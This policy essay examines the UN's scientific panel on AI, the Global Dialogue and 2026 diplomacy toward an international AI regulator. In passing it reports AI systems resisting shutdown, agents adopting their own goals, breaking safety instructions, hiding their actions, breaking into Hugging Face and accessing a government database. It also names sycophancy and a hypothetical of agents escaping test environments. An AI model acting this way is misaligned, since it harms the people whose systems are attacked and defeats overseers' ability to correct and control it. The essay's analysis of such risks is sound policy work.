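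Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the panel has no plenary of governments to set its procedures and approve its summaries. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and, in Oweke's account, settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must decide themselves how the panel selects evidence, reviews drafts and handles disagreement.

The panel is well insulated by Haas's standard, because no government can change its conclusions, but its funding and mandate are less secure. The UN provides staff from its existing budget, and everything else depends on donations, which had come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund by July 2026. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. By then the panel may have published only one full report.

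### The vote and the American objection

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the result was 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

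The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, regretted the vote and repeated their call for comprehensive international frameworks on AI. Spain's delegate replied that AI creates interdependence that no state can govern alone.

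The charge of regulation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which does not even let the panel recommend a rule. It makes more sense as a prediction that the panel's findings will lead to rules, which Guterres hopes they will. In its statement the same day, the Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' bloc, asked for the findings to inform the Dialogue's policy discussions. A government that opposes international rules has reason to oppose a panel if it expects the findings to lead to them. The American objection may equally reflect a broader hostility to the UN, since it came a month after President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and many other international bodies.

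The United States had let the resolution itself pass in August 2025 without forcing a vote. It could have forced one, as it did the same day on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Ukraine had a narrower complaint, about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a managerial role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and settling differences.

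The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, the most the resolution allows, and the American members kept their seats despite their government's vote. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both international assessments. This should reduce duplication, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than if they were fully separate.

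### A report in three months and a brief in two

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told journalists at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke.

The panel's central warning is that AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone can measure or govern it. It found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Companies and public bodies already use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but they rarely measure whether these instruments work.

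Much of the report is about who has power over AI. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The main discussions of AI governance do not include 118 countries, mostly in the global South.

The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer. It found that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. It could not say whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how AI will affect overall employment. These gaps would make it hard to derive a numerical limit from the report in the way negotiators did from the values for ozone-destroying chemicals.

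An annual report can track slow-changing problems such as unequal access to computing, but its figures on AI capabilities will be out of date within months. According to the report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Ressa acknowledged at the launch that the numbers ran only to May, which already felt like a while ago in this field.

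The panel uses thematic briefs to respond faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The panel published its assessment on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions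 and hide what they have done.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, stresses that the panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and points to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as models. This is about as close to a recommendation as its mandate allows. The committee on atomic radiation had taken a similar position on nuclear tests in 1958.

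Oweke notes that the briefs, which are quicker to produce, receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released this one in an unedited version. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue that May, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

### What the Global Dialogue can decide

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside an existing UN conference on AI. Delegates from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The panel presented its preliminary report, which governments had received five days earlier. The Dialogue is open to companies, researchers and campaign groups as well as states.

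At the report's launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and undermine its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe anything, and that the prescribing would happen in Geneva the following week.

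The resolution does not give the Dialogue that power. The Dialogue is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing experience, and meets for at most two days a year. Its co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution contains no procedure for voting on rules or opening treaty negotiations. The United Nations had expected only "non-binding outputs" from the start, in its *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

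The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York, have a slightly stronger mandate. They must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will be used in the review of the Global Digital Compact. In July 2025 the negotiators were still considering a declaration, which would have been no more binding but would have required governments to negotiate a text.

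A finding in the panel's report can therefore be taken up in the Dialogue, then in a summary, a set of common understandings and a review, without creating a legal duty at any stage. States can still negotiate a treaty elsewhere and use the panel's findings when they do. The ozone panels also report on a fixed timetable, but the parties they report to can respond by tightening a limit.

### Disputes over the panel's methods

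A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not explained how it reached its conclusions. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which findings the members disputed, or why catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI received more attention than the harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not oppose having a panel, since Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

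Ressa had partly answered this at the launch. She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report was the minimum on which all 40 members agreed, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is a reasonable way to write a first report in a few weeks, but her account confirms that the published text does not show the range of opinion, which a government deciding how cautious to be would want to know. The IPCC's fixed terms for probability would help, and Tucker and colleagues recommend something similar.

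They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's conclusions. According to the September press release, the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on matters of substance.

The panel's independence from industry is more doubtful. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to Oweke, who adds that some of these companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and candidates had to disclose their interests. But Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individual members, and no figures for how much each donor had given. They call for a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on when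 members must step aside, though they say they have no evidence of capture.

Excluding company employees would also have a drawback, because few outsiders know how the most advanced systems work. The ozone treaty's technology panel needed industry engineers for the same reason, but some of their employers stood to profit from substitutes for the restricted chemicals. It is not clear that any AI company would gain from stricter limits on the technology they all sell. The four company employees cannot outvote the panel's other 36 members. The panel's reliance on benchmark scores and other evidence that comes largely from developers is a greater problem, and the panel itself warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own products.

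In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) raises a different objection by comparing the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 kept the idea that people design a system's autonomy. The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that this makes AI look like a force of nature and lets companies escape responsibility for what they build. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "developed" sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, without mentioning the companies whose training methods encouraged it.

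The criticism of the definition is fair, and it matters because countries without their own AI researchers may copy the definition into law. The criticism is less convincing when applied to the whole report, which attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions" and points out that private firms control training data, safeguards and release. Bengio also told journalists at the launch that the technology "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, wants the panel to go further and make the ownership and business model of large technology companies its central finding.

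Salvaggio also argues that when AI systems are reported to lie, the behaviour is engineered rather than independent. The Hugging Face incident makes that distinction harder to apply. If the panel is right, the agents pursued goals that their developers had not intended, but the developers had still chosen the training methods and neglected basic security. A regulator would need to know about both the agents' unintended goals and the developers' decisions and failures.

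## Would a panel speed up an AI regulator or take its place?

Lawmakers began writing binding rules for AI before either international scientific assessment existed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's institutions agreed on its main terms in December 2023. That agreement came five months before the first interim version of the International AI Safety Report, and more than two years before the UN panel had any members.

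### Binding rules that came first

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets duties for others. It also covers the most capable general-purpose models. If a company uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine companies that do not comply, including foreign ones that sell in the EU.

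Experts did influence the Act. Its preamble cites 2019 ethics guidelines from a group appointed by the Commission. That group included company employees and campaigners as well as academics, and it was free to make recommendations. The Act also provides for its own scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. As with the Montreal Protocol, the permanent panel came after the rules. The 10²⁵ threshold, like the 30 per cent cut in the first sulphur protocol, gave lawmakers a usable line before anyone could calculate a better one, though it was not a scientific finding about where danger begins.

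The Norwegian opinion article *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse* (Hauglid, 2026) compares relying on the EU AI Act to guard against an AI catastrophe with relying on the rules for New Year's fireworks to guard against a nuclear accident. The comparison is too harsh on the Act's rules for the most capable models, since the preamble lists problems of human control among the risks. But the EU has little power over a model that a company builds and uses only abroad.

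The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI, assess the risks, and give people a remedy when things go wrong. In practice the treaty works like a framework convention. It leaves states some choice in how they deal with private companies, excludes national defence and sets no limit on how capable an AI system may be.

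Binding AI rules therefore do not require a global scientific consensus. States might still need one before they accept a common limit on AI capabilities, which neither law sets.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland and 19 others issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most advanced AI models. The statement asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating" an international body that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

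Such an institution would be an international regulator, but the signatories committed only to exploring it. They represented the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) pointed out the day after the launch that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

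The statement credits warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and does not name the UN panel. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on the same day, too late to have prompted the call. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, was already consulting foreign colleagues by 16 September, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said he was doing so because the heads of three large American AI companies had warned about developments in their own businesses. He added that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The panel's July report may have influenced some signatories, but the most direct evidence points to the executives' warnings.

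The panel was more visible two days later, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, attended. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, includes the panel's brief in the background to the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center reports that China took the opposite position, but that the two powers had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

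### Bridgetown and the committee vote

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres asked states to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it ready within a year. He suggested modest starting points, which The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists as safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

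Guterres did cite the panel in Bridgetown, but for a different purpose. The day before, the panel had published a brief on helping countries build their own AI capacity. The brief stresses that testing AI systems in their own languages helps countries find out where the systems are unsafe. That finding supports his proposed fund for poorer countries, but has little to do with whether states should create a regulator.

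A day after the summit, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Russia introduced the draft, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirmed the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI and supported the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, as RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes, but it did not propose a regulator.

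China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*. Norway voted against, although its prime minister had led the September call. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the EU objected to the draft as an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun, and that Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly on procedural grounds. None of the reported objections concerned the panel's findings. The vote is therefore better evidence of distrust of the sponsor and disputes over procedure than of support for binding rules. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

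### How a panel could bring a regulator closer

An institution that convenes states when AI crosses a capability threshold needs that threshold to be defined first. In May 2024, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, the September call mentioned thresholds but still did not specify any.

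Scientists could do much of the groundwork. For hacking, they could define the skill, choose a test, and estimate how much results vary between runs and what a model with a given score can do in practice. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The same division of labour produced the ozone-depleting potentials in the Montreal Protocol. In Bridgetown, Guterres likewise asked for comparable assessments and common terms (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, in Chinese).

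A panel would help most in countries that cannot test frontier models themselves. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Their governments are unlikely to accept inspections or trade restrictions based only on findings from an American company or a British institute. An assessment by experts from 37 countries is harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders.

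The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every state gives the UN process its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. A panel can help small states understand the problem better, but that may not make them or other states more willing to compromise.

The panel's schedule could also force discussion. Its first full report is due in 2027, before the second Dialogue on 3 and 4 May, and the review of the Global Digital Compact follows in the session that begins that September. The panel released its September brief unedited so that visiting leaders would have it, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). But these dates only schedule discussion and don't require governments to decide anything. Guterres's deadline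 may also lose force, because he leaves office at the end of December 2026 and his successor may have other priorities.

### How a panel could take its place

A minister who wants to appear active on AI can now point to a panel, a Dialogue, a proposed fund and several summits. The first Dialogue took months of consultations on several continents and ended in an 18-page summary. This activity may satisfy some of the voters and companies who would otherwise demand rules. It can also take up diplomats' time. The November vote is a small example, in which states divided 79 to 57 over a text that would regulate nothing. Nobody knows whether the diplomats would otherwise have negotiated anything more useful.

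Annual reports also make it easy to postpone a decision, because governments can always wait for a better report. A year's delay matters more for AI than it did for CFCs. The clearest sign that the panel was taking a regulator's place would be if a government refused to negotiate until the panel had reported again. In the Security Council, the United States instead objected to global governance as such, and another report is unlikely to change that.

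The ban on recommendations creates a different risk, that the panel will describe a problem vividly but leave readers with a poor idea of what the law could do about it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the September brief already did this. They say it treats the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure to align the agents with human intentions, which makes corporate misconduct look like a technical puzzle. They want more attention to corporate liability, which courts already know how to apply. If they are right, the panel could weaken the case for using existing law as well as for a new regulator. However, the brief did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and courts can hear cases regardless of what the panel says.

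There is also reason to doubt that governments set up the AI panel as a substitute for regulation. In 1955 and again in 1987, American officials who did not want a treaty supported a scientific body partly to avoid one. If the United States had seen the AI panel as a harmless alternative to regulation, it would have had reason to welcome it. Instead, in 2026 it voted against the panel's membership and told the Security Council that dialogue must not lead to governance. This evidence is not conclusive, because the United States is hostile to the UN more broadly, and a panel can still reduce pressure for regulation even if no government intended it to.

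### Two objections to the whole argument

Some sceptics think a panel will make little difference, because the interests of the United States and China will decide whether a regulator exists. The events of autumn 2026 mostly support them. The warnings that moved Støre came from company executives, and the two countries made their deal on incidents while disagreeing about global governance. But even if a panel cannot start negotiations, it may shorten them. The test-ban experts waited eighteen years for governments to negotiate, and their monitoring system was then ready to use.

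Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, argues that international research should come before international regulation. He has a point about premature rules, because a limit based on a poor measure can burden harmless systems, miss dangerous ones and be hard to remove once companies have adapted to it.

But much of the necessary research depends on evidence that companies may keep to themselves. A duty to report incidents or admit independent evaluators is itself a regulation, and in AI it may have to come before good research. Frazier's "research first" approach also needs a stopping point, like the one the US Congress set for CFCs in 1977, or a government could put off regulation indefinitely. The sensible compromise is to require disclosure early and delay limits on capabilities until researchers can measure those capabilities better.

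### AI compared with ozone and climate

Ozone is the most encouraging precedent for an AI regulator, and climate is the usual warning. AI resembles each of them in some respects:

| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | Climate | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few chemical companies | Nearly every business and household | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | Known, but not yet on sale | Available for many uses, at varying cost | No safe equivalent of a more capable model |
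| Quantity to limit | Tonnes, weighted by ozone destroyed | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Training computation, a rough guide to capability |
| Knowable threshold | Not needed for a gradual phase-out | Very uncertain | Very uncertain |
| Gains from acting alone | Large for the United States | Small for most countries | Some protection at home, but a risk of falling behind |
| Trade leverage | Strong | Weak and disputed | Potentially strong |
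| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Who holds the evidence | Public scientists on the atmosphere, companies on substitutes | Mostly public scientists | Mostly companies |

The small number of AI producers would leave a regulator with few companies to watch, but it also gives a veto to the states where they operate. The United States had the largest CFC producer and led the campaign for controls on CFCs. It also has most of the leading AI companies, but its government opposes a global regulator. AI executives' warnings may turn out to resemble DuPont's change of position in 1986, which split the industry's opposition. But DuPont could hope to sell its customers a more expensive substitute, while an AI company that holds back a stronger model can only keep selling the weaker one, which suits it only if its rivals have to hold back too.

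Measuring AI is harder than measuring CFCs. A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys about as much ozone whichever factory made it, whereas companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a company could match a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations using only an eighth as many. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also writes that the challenge is moving from models to agents. The danger then depends partly on what tools people give a model and how many copies they run.

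AI also differs from the Magdeburg experiment in that a single developer may be able to cross a dangerous threshold alone. In the experiment, only the group's total mattered, so generous players could make up for selfish ones. If ten AI developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If five of them stop, it falls to about 23 per cent, and those five can't offset the remaining risk by being more careful. Partial agreements are still worth having, but they leave a larger gap than they would for emissions.

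A country can gain something by acting alone, for instance by testing AI systems before hospitals use them, but it cannot protect itself fully because an agent running abroad can still attack its networks. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Trade measures may be the most promising similarity with ozone. In Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed making market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a French initiative that 18 heads of state and government had signed. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make the right to cut off a model in an emergency a condition of buying it. Barbados could hardly impose that alone, but a group that included the EU might. Such measures cause resentment,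 as the EU's carbon charge on imports has. They would also work badly if the group depended on American models and chips more than American companies depended on its customers.

AI is harder to deal with than either of the older problems because of how fast it changes and who holds the evidence. A panel can't help with either difficulty by writing better reports.

### Design choices and their costs

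Governments could most usefully copy the ozone treaty's clause that requires them to review their rules after each assessment. Experts then know which decision their report will inform, and governments have to respond to it. But this requires a treaty, and a fixed review gives governments a reason to fight over the timing of reports, as the dispute over the IPCC's next assessment shows.

A review achieves little if every change then needs ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol, adjustments tighten existing limits for all parties without ratification. The AI Act's procedure is even quicker, since the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. Such procedures require states to give up some control in advance, which the US Senate would be unlikely to accept. They also let governments make mistakes quickly,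 so relaxing a limit should be as easy as tightening it.

A technical panel on verification would study whether anyone could detect violations, such as an undeclared training run. Negotiators could then adopt a tested system, as they did with the seismologists' network in the 1990s. But designing checks for AI could take years, and inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Governments would probably need a separate body, because the UN panel's mandate excludes military uses but data centres can serve both civilian and military customers.

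Any of these bodies would need access to company data. Under the September call, evaluators would have "sufficient access to assess risks", but the call doesn't specify who they would be. A company has good reason not to show its unreleased models to 40 experts from 37 countries, some of whom may have ties to rivals or foreign governments. National institutes could examine the models instead and give the panel their results in a common format. The panel would then have to trust tests it had not run, and countries without an institute would have to trust those that have one.

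Governments could also start a negotiating body now, alongside the panel. They did this for climate from 1991, and their negotiators could use the IPCC's work without waiting for the next assessment. But the panel's experts would face more pressure, because each finding would help one side in the negotiations. Negotiations also take staff and money. Zambia abstained in November because poorer countries had no secure funding to participate meaningfully even in the second Dialogue. And if the United States stayed away, other governments might spend years on a treaty that did not cover the leading companies.

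### One finding under each design

A hypothetical finding shows how much the design matters. Researchers have a standard test of 100 hacking tasks. In March 2028, the panel reports that an agent able to solve 60 of them can usually break out of the environments where companies test their models. The best model on sale solves 52, and the best score is rising by 2 points a month, so a model on sale will probably reach 60 in July.

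Under the present arrangement, delegates discuss the finding at that year's Dialogue, the co-chairs mention it in their summary, and no company or state has to do anything. A treaty with annual meetings each November would produce different results depending on its procedure:

| Procedure | When a limit takes effect | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause, with an amendment that takes two years to ratify | November 2030 | 100, reached in March 2030 |
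| Ozone-style adjustment, six months after the November vote | May 2029 | 80 |
| Emergency meeting within two months, with effect a month later | June 2028 | 58 |

The procedure that worked well for CFCs would therefore be ten months too late. The parties could make up for a slow procedure by acting on a lower score. They would have to subtract the points that models gain during the delay from the dangerous score:

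60 − (14 months × 2 points) = 32

For the emergency procedure, the trigger is 60 − (3 × 2), or 54, which does not apply to the model now on sale. A trigger of 32 would have applied to models long before they were dangerous, and companies could fairly have complained.

A verification panel would then check whether the scores can be trusted. Suppose it finds that the same agent can score 4 points too low on a bad run. To catch every agent with a true score of 54, the parties would have to act at a measured score of 50, which the model on sale has already passed. The panel can work out the options, but the parties must decide whether to restrict a product that people are using or accept some risk of missing a dangerous one.

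A panel with access to company data could warn the company and its government as soon as an unreleased model became dangerous. If companies use their models internally for four months before selling them, the best unreleased model already solves 60 tasks in March. A panel that sees only public models would warn that the danger is four months away when it already exists inside a laboratory. But even with access, a rule that applies only at release would not help. The treaty would have to cover internal use, which is harder to check and which companies would resist more strongly.

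If there is no treaty yet, a parallel negotiating body can use the panel's finding in its draft. For example, negotiators might already have a draft article with the threshold left blank, and at their next session write in a test score of 60, in brackets to show it isn't agreed. One government might propose 75 because its leading company expects to reach 60 first. The panel's experts can explain what an agent that scores 75 is able to do, and the government then has to defend its number to the others. The threshold binds no one until the treaty is in force, and by then the negotiators will probably need a harder test.
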